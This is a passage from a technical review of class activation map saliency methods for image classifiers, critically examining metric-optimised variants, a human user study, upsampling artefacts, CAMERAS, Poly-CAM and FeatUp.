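Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, Chowdhury and colleagues reported an Average Drop of 12.7%, Poppi and colleagues reported 33.0%, and *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reported 54.1%. Differences in software and masking details probably explain the gap. It is too large to be due to chance, since the 54.1% figure comes from 500 random images and has a standard error of only 1.4 points.

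### Methods built around a measure

Some newer methods start from the test and look for the map that does best on it. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, search for the best channel weights w_k separately for every image. They build the map Σ_k w_k A_ijk, enlarge and normalise it to get M(w), mask the image with it, and adjust the weights to maximise the class score:

max over w of y^c(x·M(w))

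Average Drop measures almost the same thing that Opti-CAM optimizes, but uses the probability instead of the score. A low Average Drop for Opti-CAM therefore mainly confirms that its search worked. In the first example image, the mask with the highest score is 1, 0, 1 and 0, which raises the score from 0.8 to 1.1 but gives contributions of 0.8 and 0.3 the same value. The objective also does not reward darkening places without influence, which may be why Opti-CAM put more of its map in the dead zone of the masked network than Grad-CAM did.

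Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, aim at a different measure, infidelity. Suppose we subtract a change I from the image. If Φ is the explanation, each pixel's change times its value in Φ should add up to the change in the score:

Σ_i I_i Φ_i = y^c(x) − y^c(x − I)

Infidelity is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, averaged over many random changes to the image. It depends on the scale of the map. If the change turns the whole image into a baseline image, the equation becomes conservation in the baseline sense.

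To reduce infidelity, Buono and colleagues replace Grad-CAM's gradients with averages over many points. They draw a reference image from a dataset, move a random part of the way from it to the input, and take the gradient there. They multiply this gradient by the difference between the two images' activations at the chosen layer and smooth the result with noise. Averaging over positions gives one weight per channel, and the weights are then used as in Grad-CAM. Because the weights already contain a difference in activations, multiplying them by the activations again distorts the total, as in LIFT-CAM, and the final map is not guaranteed to satisfy the equation that motivated the method.

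The method was tested with 19 measures. On VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, its infidelity was 4.99, compared with 5.73 for HiResCAM and 8.12 for Grad-CAM. On 5,000 images, its insertion score was 0.65 on VGG-16, where the next best method scored 0.62, and 0.87 on ResNet-50, where several others scored 0.86. Its deletion score was about equal to that of the best older methods, though Score-CAM did slightly better on AlexNet.

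The differences in infidelity on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, are much larger, but they probably reflect the size of the map values more than their accuracy. On VGG-16, Expected Grad-CAM scored 4.7 × 10⁷ and Grad-CAM 1,592 × 10⁷, where lower is better. A blank map's infidelity equals the average squared change in the class score. To match Expected Grad-CAM's result, it would need changes of almost 7,000, and class scores rarely exceed a few dozen. A blank map would therefore almost certainly have beaten every method in this comparison.

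SyCAM, a program by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, searches for a formula for the channel weights that scores well on a measure the user chooses. It starts from the weights of Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, along with versions of the Grad-CAM weights that keep only the 5, 10, 20 or 50 largest. It combines these by addition, multiplication and ReLU, discards formulas that give the same result on ten test images, and tries the rest on growing sets of images. After a fixed time, usually 24 hours, it returns the best formula found.

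For Average Drop on VGG-16 and 2,510 Pascal VOC images, the search found the sum of the Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weights, which lowered the drop from Score-CAM's 16.17% to 15.63%. For ResNet-50 and the paper's version of deletion, in which higher is better, the best formula scored 0.3619 and Ablation-CAM scored 0.3601. The paper describes no separate images for a final test, so part of these small gains may come from choosing among many formulas on the same data.

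The choice of measure mattered more. On VGG-19, with 30 masking steps, the search for the best deletion score returned exactly the Ablation-CAM weights, while the search for the best insertion score on the same network and images returned the Score-CAM weights with gradient terms added. Deletion and insertion are both supposed to measure whether a map finds what the model used, but different maps scored best on each.

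Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also tuned maps to agree with doctors. They used 2,913 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients in which experts had outlined the infected areas. The share of the map's total that falls inside the outline was 0.157 for Grad-CAM and 0.161 for SyCAM. The increase came mainly from raising the Grad-CAM weights to the fifth power, which concentrates the map on a few channels. In one X-ray, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ strongly marked a region outside the body, while the map tuned to the expert outlines was more concentrated on the infection.

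Although this looks like an improvement, the mark outside the body may have been a real sign that the classifier relied on something irrelevant, such as a label on the X-ray. The classifier was a ResNet-50, and at its last layer Grad-CAM shows what each cell contributes to the score. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues acknowledge that such measures assume the model uses the outlined area. When it doesn't, tuning the map to the outline hides the fault that a user most needs to see.

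### An adaptive method without an objective

*One Size Doesn't Fit All* introduces ADAPT-CAM, which optimises no score. It sets its parameters from the gradients of each image. For every channel, it multiplies the positive gradients by a measure of how much each activation stands out from its neighbours, and adds up the results. It reduces the weight of channels whose gradients change quickly, because a gradient is then a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. Finally, it ranks the channels and multiplies the weight of the channel with rank r by

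exp(−(r − 1)/K)

where K marks the point in the ranking after which further channels add little. If K is 10, the eleventh channel keeps 37% of its weight. The final weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the map fails conservation for the same reason as Score-CAM. Because each channel has a single weight for the whole grid, ADAPT-CAM also lacks location faithfulness.

On ResNet-50 and 500 ImageNet photographs, ADAPT-CAM had an Average Drop of 19.1%, while the next best method had 41.2%. Its leads in insertion (0.530 to 0.523) and deletion (0.084 to 0.088) were smaller than the standard errors. The pattern was similar on DenseNet-121. Wider maps would be expected to improve Average Drop, which rewards width, much more than insertion and deletion, which depend on order. Measuring the maps' complexity would show whether width is the reason. On the two transformers, ADAPT-CAM also had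 a clear lead in deletion, for example 0.352 to 0.484 on ViT-B/16, which width alone does not explain.

EigenCAM, which uses neither the class nor the head, ranked second for deletion on both convolutional networks. It can do well because the main pattern in a photograph is usually the object the label names. A good deletion score on such photographs is therefore weak evidence that a method follows the classifier.

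A method tuned to a measure can still be compared with others on that measure if the measure is the goal, as when someone wants the mask that best preserves a prediction. But the score is weak evidence of whether the map describes the original computation. Checking that requires a test that the method was not designed to pass and that has a known right answer, such as the network with a dead zone.

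### Masking scores and human users

Another independent test is whether maps help people. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME, which alters segments of an image and measures how the output changes. Their 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps. They then estimated the percentage of images in the class that a ResNet-50 classifies correctly, and predicted whether it would be right on each of six more photographs.

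| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |

Participants shown Grad-CAM maps estimated the accuracy significantly better than the other two groups. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group, but not significantly fewer than the guided backpropagation group. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven mathematical measures, although Grad-CAM did better on insertion.

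Grad-CAM's advantage may partly come from the display, since its maps were laid over the photograph while those from guided backpropagation had no background image, although all groups also saw the original photographs above the maps. The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show that any of the maps helped. Participants got 37% to 40% of their predictions wrong, which is only somewhat better than guessing.

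Kares and colleagues also tested whether participants judged a class more accurately when its maps had better scores. For guided backpropagation and LIME, participants' estimates were more accurate for classes with better deletion scores, but the link was not significant for Grad-CAM. For LIME, estimates were less accurate for classes with better insertion scores. These results are based on only 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it probably overstates their significance.

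Kares and colleagues suggest, based on the scores, that guided backpropagation may suit audits in which faithfulness to the model matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Its maps changed little when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights, which is a strong reason for caution.

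## How upsampling changes the map and creates artefacts

The results on conservation and location faithfulness apply to the grid map, while people and masking tests use the enlarged pixel map. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) reports that 99.9% of the values in the enlarged map are interpolated when a ResNet's grid is 7 × 7. The interpolation rule affects the shape of the bright regions, the map's total and which parts of the image appear to matter.

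### A tent on every cell

Bilinear upsampling places a copy of one fixed shape, or kernel, on every cell, multiplies it by the cell's value and adds up the copies. In one dimension the kernel is a tent. It equals 1 at the centre of the cell and falls in a straight line to 0 at the centres of the two neighbouring cells. If s is the enlargement factor (16 for VGG-16) and t is the distance from the centre in pixels, then

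T(t) = max(0, 1 − |t|/s)

For an image, the kernel is the product of a horizontal and a vertical tent:

L_xy = Σ_ij L_ij T(x − x_i) T(y − y_j)

where (x_i, y_j) is the pixel position of the centre of cell (i,j). Halfway between two cells with values 8 and 4, the map has the value 6.

The product of two tents is not round. Take a single cell with the value 1 among zeros, and let a and b be the horizontal and vertical distances from its centre, in units of s. The map's value at that point is

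(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab

Close to the centre, ab is much smaller than a and b, so points with the same a + b have nearly the same value. These points form a rhombus with corners directly above, below, left and right of the centre. The contour for the value 0.8 extends 3.2 pixels horizontally but 2.4 diagonally. Farther out, the sides bulge until the contour is almost round. The contour for 0.1 extends 14.4 pixels horizontally and 15.5 diagonally.

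The slope of the map also changes abruptly at the cell centres. If three neighbouring cells have the values 2, 8 and 3, the map rises by 0.375 per pixel up to the centre of the middle cell and then falls by 0.3125 per pixel. A similar break occurs in the pixel rows above and below, forming a vertical crease. A horizontal crease forms in the same way, and the two cross at the peak. The creases always lie on lines through the cell centres, whatever the photograph contains. Kim and colleagues found cross and rhombus patterns in overlays made with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ and attributed them to bilinear upsampling.

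The size of the positive region also depends on whether the software rectifies the map, setting negative values to zero, before or after upsampling. Between neighbouring cells with values 8 and −8, the positive region extends 8 pixels from the positive cell's centre if the software upsamples first, and 16 pixels if it rectifies first.

### Alignment and the total

The values of a tent add up to s over all pixels, so those of the two-dimensional kernel add up to s², or 256 for VGG-16. A grid map that totals 8 becomes a pixel map that totals about 2,048. Dividing every pixel by 256 restores the total only if all cells receive the same weight, which depends on how the software aligns the grid with the pixels.

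With half-pixel alignment, the centre of each cell is the centre of the block of pixels it covers. Pixels beyond the outermost centres take the value of the nearest cell. With corner alignment, the software stretches the grid so that the centres of the outermost cells fall on the outermost pixels. The table shows both conventions for three cells enlarged to six pixels.

| Pixel | Half-pixel alignment | Corner alignment |
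|---|---|---|
| 1 | L₁ | L₁ |
| 2 | 0.75 L₁ + 0.25 L₂ | 0.6 L₁ + 0.4 L₂ |
| 3 | 0.25 L₁ + 0.75 L₂ | 0.2 L₁ + 0.8 L₂ |
| 4 | 0.75 L₂ + 0.25 L₃ | 0.8 L₂ + 0.2 L₃ |
| 5 | 0.25 L₂ + 0.75 L₃ | 0.4 L₂ + 0.6 L₃ |
| 6 | L₃ | L₃ |
| Total | 2 L₁ + 2 L₂ + 2 L₃ | 1.8 L₁ + 2.4 L₂ + 1.8 L₃ |

Half-pixel alignment gives every cell the weight 2, so halving the pixel values restores the original total exactly. Corner alignment gives the middle cell more weight than the others. If the middle cell has the value 6 and the others are zero, the halved pixel map totals 7.2, but it totals 5.4 if the 6 is in the first cell instead.

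The effect is larger in two dimensions. When corner alignment enlarges a 14 × 14 grid to 224 × 224 pixels, an interior cell receives a weight of about 294, an edge cell about 156 and a corner cell about 82. Evidence in the interior therefore adds more than three times as much to the map's total as equal evidence in a corner. Dividing by a single number cannot correct this. For sums by region, it is better to use half-pixel alignment or add up the grid cells directly.

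### Receptive fields and Gaussian upsampling

A pixel map with the right total may still put the values in the wrong places, because a cell depends on much more of the image than its tent covers. In VGG-16, the receptive field of a cell in the last convolutional layer is 196 pixels wide, while the tent is only 32 pixels wide. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that this mismatch removes any strict guarantee for CAM maps, even on ResNets.

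A similar problem affects networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples and display the similarities as a heat map. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) observe that the highlighted region often depends on pixels outside it. They propose measures of this misalignment and a method to compensate for it.

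Pixels within a receptive field do not all have the same influence. The effective receptive field accounts for this, and earlier research had found that it resembles a Gaussian, or bell curve. Kim and colleagues estimated it for VGG-16 by computing the gradient of the last feature map with respect to the image and averaging over various images. A two-dimensional Gaussian fitted the result closely (R² = 0.9905), with standard deviations of 31.8 pixels horizontally and 33.4 vertically.

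They then replaced the tent with this Gaussian:

L_xy = Σ_ij L_ij exp[ −(x − 16i)²/(2σ_X²) − (y − 16j)²/(2σ_Y²) ]

A tent with s = 16 has a standard deviation of s/√6, or 6.5 pixels, so the Gaussian is about five times as wide. The Gaussian has no creases, and its contours are almost circular. Extended-CAM combines the Gaussian kernel with the gradient-times-activation map.

The fit supports the objection to bilinear upsampling. Only about 4% of the fitted Gaussian lies over the cell's own patch of 16 × 16 pixels, so the cell's value depends mostly on pixels outside that patch.

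But the Gaussian describes an average over many images. In a particular photograph, a cell may respond mainly to a dog's ear 50 pixels from the cell's centre. Gaussian upsampling still puts that cell's highest value at the centre. It gives a reasonable idea of how far away the relevant pixels might be, but doesn't show where they are.

### What the Gaussian formula conserves

The upsampling formula of Kim and colleagues does not preserve the total of the grid map. The values of one full Gaussian kernel add up to 2πσ_Xσ_Y, or about 6,660, compared with 256 for the bilinear kernel. This constant factor would be easy to remove, but it is harder to correct for the part of the Gaussian that falls outside the image when a cell is near the border. If each kernel is centred on its cell, a cell in the middle keeps 99.8% of its kernel inside the image, while a corner cell keeps only 36%.

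The formula also places each kernel at a multiple of 16 pixels, which is the edge of a cell, so the whole map shifts by about 8 pixels.

The loss at the borders can create a pattern on its own. If every grid cell has the value 1, bilinear upsampling gives 1 at every pixel. The Gaussian formula, even with centred kernels, gives about 26 in the middle of the image, 13 halfway along each side and 6.5 in the corners. After min–max normalisation, the overlay has a bright centre and fades to zero in the corners, although all cells contributed equally.

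Dividing each kernel by the sum of its own values inside the image makes the formula conserve:

L_xy = Σ_ij L_ij K_ij(x,y) / Σ_x′y′ K_ij(x′,y′)

where K_ij is the Gaussian for cell (i,j). The pixel map then has exactly the same total as the grid map. A uniform grid map would still come out about 30% darker along the sides than in the centre. Dividing by the sum of all kernels at each pixel would keep it uniform, but would no longer conserve the total. Bilinear upsampling with half-pixel alignment does both.

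Conservation also does not prevent large positive and negative values from cancelling. Kim and colleagues consider this blending a natural way to include negative evidence, but it can weaken and shift a peak. If two neighbouring cells have values 8 and −8, the unnormalised Gaussian map peaks at only about 2.4, roughly 24 pixels beyond the centre of the positive cell. A lone cell with the value 8 would produce a peak of 8 at its centre.

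### Masking results for Extended-CAM

Kim and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 with the PASCAL VOC 2007 validation images. They first masked each image with its own map, as is usual, and measured Average Drop and Increase in Confidence. Extended-CAM's wider maps leave more of the image visible, so they added a test that fixes the visible area by keeping only the half of the pixels with the highest map values. All results are in per cent.

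| Method | Average Drop, own mask | Increase, own mask | Average Drop, fixed area | Increase, fixed area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 46.56 | 13.42 | 47.94 | 16.39 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 36.84 | 17.05 | 45.60 | 15.10 |
| Extended-CAM | 21.89 | 28.72 | 39.86 | 20.72 |

Extended-CAM did best in both tests, but fixing the area reduced its lead over Grad-CAM in Average Drop from 24.7 points to 8.1. Most of the original lead may therefore have come from its maps highlighting a larger area.

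They also tried each grid map with both upsampling methods, again with a fixed area.

| Grid map | Upsampling | Average Drop | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | bilinear | 47.94 | 16.39 |
| Grad-CAM | Gaussian | 43.64 | 17.46 |
| Grad-CAM++ | bilinear | 45.60 | 15.10 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Gaussian | 47.79 | 13.99 |
| Gradient times activation | bilinear | 79.23 | 4.02 |
| Gradient times activation | Gaussian | 39.86 | 20.72 |

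With bilinear upsampling, the gradient-times-activation map did far worse than all the others, although its grid map comes closest to the score and stays blank in unused cells. With Gaussian upsampling, the same grid map did best. Changing the upsampling made a difference of 39 points, while switching between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ made a difference of only 2 to 4.

Kim and colleagues attribute the results to smoothness. In their view, averaging the gradients over the grid, as Grad-CAM does, smooths the map by an arbitrary amount, while the Gaussian smooths it by the right amount. Using both smooths the map twice, and using neither leaves it too rough. They report that a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 pixels gives results quite similar to Grad-CAM's.

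The table supports only part of this explanation. Smoothing twice improved Grad-CAM's result and worsened Grad-CAM++'s, though both still did worse than Extended-CAM. Averaging gradients also differs from blurring a map. In the earlier two-cell example, where the correct map is (2, 0), a blur might give (1, 1), but Grad-CAM gives (1, 3). Most importantly, the table compares combinations of methods, not different widths of the Gaussian. Showing that the effective receptive field determines the right width would require testing several widths and finding that Average Drop is lowest near 32 pixels and rises on both sides.

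The shape of the mask probably contributes to the very poor result with bilinear upsampling. Without averaging or blurring, neighbouring cells can have very different values, so the highest-scoring half of the pixels may consist of many separate fragments. This makes the photograph hard to recognise, even if the fragments lie over the most important cells. Hiding a patch's surroundings also changes the activations of the cell above it, because they depend on those surroundings.

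Smoothing therefore helps if the aim is to choose pixels that preserve a prediction, but this is much weaker evidence that Extended-CAM shows more accurately where the original prediction came from. The Gaussian formula's bright centre may also have helped, since photographs often have their subject in the middle. A plain disc covering the central half of the image would be a useful control because it is smooth, compact and independent of the network.

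Other evaluations are also sensitive to upsampling. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) repeated an experiment with a linear upsampling method instead of a bilinear one. The measured effect halved, and all the methods appeared to discriminate less well than plain gradients. The main difference under study, between maps made from activations and from biases, remained highly significant in all but one layer.

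### Blank cells and blank pixels

We can check whether the enlarged map marks the right places by using the network with a dead zone, because we know which pixels it doesn't use. Masking scores cannot settle this. The network's head ignores the lower 9 of the 14 grid rows, and HiResCAM correctly leaves those rows blank. The centre of the fifth row is 72 pixels from the top of the image, and its tent ends 16 pixels further down. As this predicts, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the enlarged map is zero from pixel row 89 to row 224, or 61% of the image.

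Pixels as far down as row 170 can affect the score, so only the 24% of the image below that row is unused. The other 82 blank rows, 37% of the image, can affect the score through the large receptive fields of the cells above. A user who assumes that blank areas are unused would be wrong about more than half of the blank area.

A Gaussian kernel would largely fill this gap. Suppose all cells in the upper five rows have the same positive value and each kernel is centred on its cell. With the fitted width, the map would fall to 51% of its maximum at row 89, 9% at row 130 and 0.4% at row 171, where the dead zone begins. This gradual decline matches the pixels' influence much better than an abrupt drop to zero at row 89.

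The Gaussian map would no longer be strictly location-faithful, because a Gaussian never reaches zero. The violation here would be tiny, about 0.1 on the scale where Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured 22.7 for Grad-CAM and 0.0 for HiResCAM. Cutting off each kernel at the edge of the cell's receptive field, 98 pixels from its centre, would remove the violation.

Upsampling does more harm where the network has a sharp boundary between used and unused pixels. In Rao and colleagues' DiFull test, four images sit side by side but pass through the network separately. If software upsamples their grid maps as one map, with cells 16 pixels wide, the tent of a cell next to a border extends 8 pixels into an image that cannot affect the score. With the fitted Gaussian, about 40% of that cell's kernel crosses the border. The pixel map can therefore be unfaithful even when the grid map is faithful. Upsampling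 each image's map separately avoids the problem.

### CAMERAS

Another approach is to enlarge the image before it enters the network, so that the network itself produces a finer grid. Jalwana and colleagues use up to seven image sizes, from 224 × 224 to about 1,000 × 1,000 pixels. At the largest size, the last grid of a ResNet has about 32 × 32 cells, each 7 pixels wide in the original image instead of 32. The receptive field has the same width in pixels, but the enlarged image is more than four times as wide, so each cell depends on a smaller part of the scene.

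For every size at which the predicted class stays the same, CAMERAS enlarges or shrinks the activations and gradients to 224 × 224 with bilinear interpolation. It averages the activations over the sizes, does the same for the gradients, and multiplies the two averages:

L_xy = ReLU( Σ_k G*_xyk A*_xyk )

where G* and A* are the averaged gradients and activations. Min–max normalisation follows. Jalwana and colleagues regard multiplying activations by their own gradients as harmful on its own, because small changes in the image can alter the gradients greatly. They use the average over sizes to reduce this noise.

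They support the method with two lemmas about interpolation. According to the lemmas, the error of bilinear interpolation grows with the difference in size between the grid and the image, so a finer grid is always at least as accurate as a coarser one. They conclude that larger inputs can only improve the map.

This is not true of interpolation in general, because a coarser grid can give a more accurate result. For example, a row with the seven values 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be recovered exactly by interpolating from the first, fourth and seventh. Interpolating from the first, third, fifth and seventh gives 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, which misses the peak. The lemmas exclude exact recovery, but if the second value is changed to 1.01, neither grid recovers the row exactly and the coarser one is still more accurate.

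The lemmas also assume that all the grids are samples of the same underlying map. But a network responds differently to a larger picture, because its filters cover smaller parts of each object. The result is therefore an average over several predictions, only one of which is the original. Requiring the same predicted class does not ensure that the network reached it in the same way.

CAMERAS does not conserve the score either, even with a single image size. It enlarges the gradients and activations separately, then multiplies them. In the two-cell example with activations (1, 3) and gradients (2, 0), the score is 2. Halfway between the cells, the enlarged gradient is 1 and the enlarged activation is 2, so their product is 2. Multiplying before enlarging would give 1. With many pixels per cell, the CAMERAS map totals about 2.67 after correction for size, rather than 2.

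Its main test was the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map lies on an object of the chosen class. The table gives the percentage of hits on 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC and about 50,000 from COCO, another collection of everyday photographs. Extremal perturbations is an older method that searches for the best mask of a fixed size.

| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
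|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| CAMERAS | 86.2 | 94.2 | 55.4 | 69.9 |

CAMERAS brings large gains on ResNet-50 but small or no gains on VGG-16. Jalwana and colleagues attribute this to ResNet's better performance. Another possible reason is the structure of the two heads. At the output of ResNet-50's last block, the gradient of the score has the same value in every cell of a channel, so averaging the gradients over image sizes only changes a constant factor. CAMERAS then amounts to original CAM with averaged activations, so the improvement must come from the finer grids rather than from a better use of the gradients.

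A finer grid directly helps in the pointing game. Bilinear interpolation never produces a value above the highest cell value it blends, so the highest pixel always lies next to a cell centre. The highest pixel of a 7 × 7 map can therefore fall in only 49 places, and it may miss a small object between them.

Jalwana and colleagues also proposed positive map density, which divides the model's confidence in the masked image by the average value of the mask. On a ResNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20 and Grad-CAM 2.33. The measure penalises wide maps, sometimes too heavily. A mask with an average of 0.25 that preserves 80% confidence scores 3.2, while a mask with an average of 0.05 that preserves only 20% scores 4. Negative map density applies the inverted mask, and lower values are better. CAMERAS scored 0.81 on this measure and Grad-CAM 0.86.

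A different kind of test changed images so that ResNet-50 would misclassify them, and penalised changes outside the regions that CAMERAS highlighted. This penalty reduced the size of the necessary changes by 56.5% on average, while the network's confidence in the wrong label stayed at 99.99%. The regions clearly matter to the network, but the comparison was with an unrestricted attack, so it does not show that another saliency map would have been less useful.

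### Detail from earlier layers

Earlier layers of a network already have finer grids, so a method can use them without enlarging the image. But their channels respond mostly to simple patterns such as edges and are less related to the class. *Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) combines earlier and later layers. It starts with the map from the last layer, doubles its size, and multiplies it by a map from an earlier layer. It repeats this until it reaches the finest layer, which has 224 × 224 cells in VGG-16.

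Let M_l be the rectified weighted sum of the channels in layer l. At each step the combined map is

P_l = Norm(M_l) · Up(P_(l+1))

The normalisation divides each value of M_l by the average of its local block. For example, suppose a cell with the value 8 corresponds to four finer cells with the values 3, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged, and multiplying them by 8 gives 24, 8, 0 and 0. Dividing by 4, because one cell has become four, gives 6, 2, 0 and 0, which add up to the original 8.

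This arithmetic is exact only if each finer cell uses its own block's value and average. The formula instead interpolates both bilinearly, which mixes values from neighbouring blocks and can change the total. Without the normalisation, the maps concentrated on a few high-contrast details such as eyes and beaks.

Even an exact division of 8 into 6 and 2 would reflect the pattern of early activations, not necessarily how much each part contributed to the score. The first map has no correct total either, because Poly-CAM gets its channel weights by masking the image, much as Score-CAM does. One version of Poly-CAM measures the network's confidence when only the pixels marked by a channel are visible, another measures how much confidence drops when those pixels are hidden, and a third adds the two. The five layers of VGG-16 have 1,472 channels in total, so the third version needs almost 3,000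 runs of the network per image.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the combined version had an insertion score of 0.61 and a deletion score of 0.15 on VGG-16, compared with 0.58 and 0.18 for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, it had 0.67 and 0.28, compared with 0.65 and 0.31 for Grad-CAM. RISE, which tests thousands of random masks, did equally well on ResNet-50. The next table shows the difference between insertion and deletion scores as Englebert and colleagues added finer layers, and for each layer's map on its own.

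| Finest layer | VGG-16, combined | VGG-16, alone | ResNet-50, combined | ResNet-50, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One earlier | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Two earlier | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Four earlier | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

On VGG-16, nearly all the improvement came from increasing the map from 14 × 14 to 28 × 28 cells. The next three steps multiplied the number of cells by 64 but raised the result by only 0.01. On ResNet-50, a 14 × 14 map from a single layer did as well as the full combination of five layers. These scores therefore give little support for most of the visible detail in a Poly-CAM map.

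Englebert and colleagues consider looking at the maps the best standard for comparison, and warn that insertion and deletion metrics should not replace it. The user ratings that Draelos and Carin collected are evidence against this, since people preferred the maps that were less faithful to the network. Detail is still attractive, as an X-ray of a broken bone shows. The ordinary CAM map covered a large area around the fracture, while Poly-CAM marked small structures that matched the bone fragment and the irregular edges. A doctor would find the Poly-CAM map more useful if the classifier really relied on those structures.

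*FeatUp* (2024) trains a separate upsampler instead of using earlier layers. The upsampler enlarges the features from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224 before the CAM map is computed. The method was evaluated on 2,000 ImageNet images using Average Drop and Average Increase. The classifier's own features remain coarse, so the new detail comes from the upsampler's estimate of what lies between the cells.

The experiment used a vision transformer, which freely mixes information from distant patches, so Mucsányi and colleagues did not guarantee that a feature describes the image at its own position. The classifier also took the maximum of each channel instead of the average. A channel with the values 4, 0, 2 and 0 and a weight of 2 therefore contributes 8 to the score, but its CAM map is 8, 0, 4 and 0, which totals 12. Upsampling can sharpen such a map, but it cannot correct the total.
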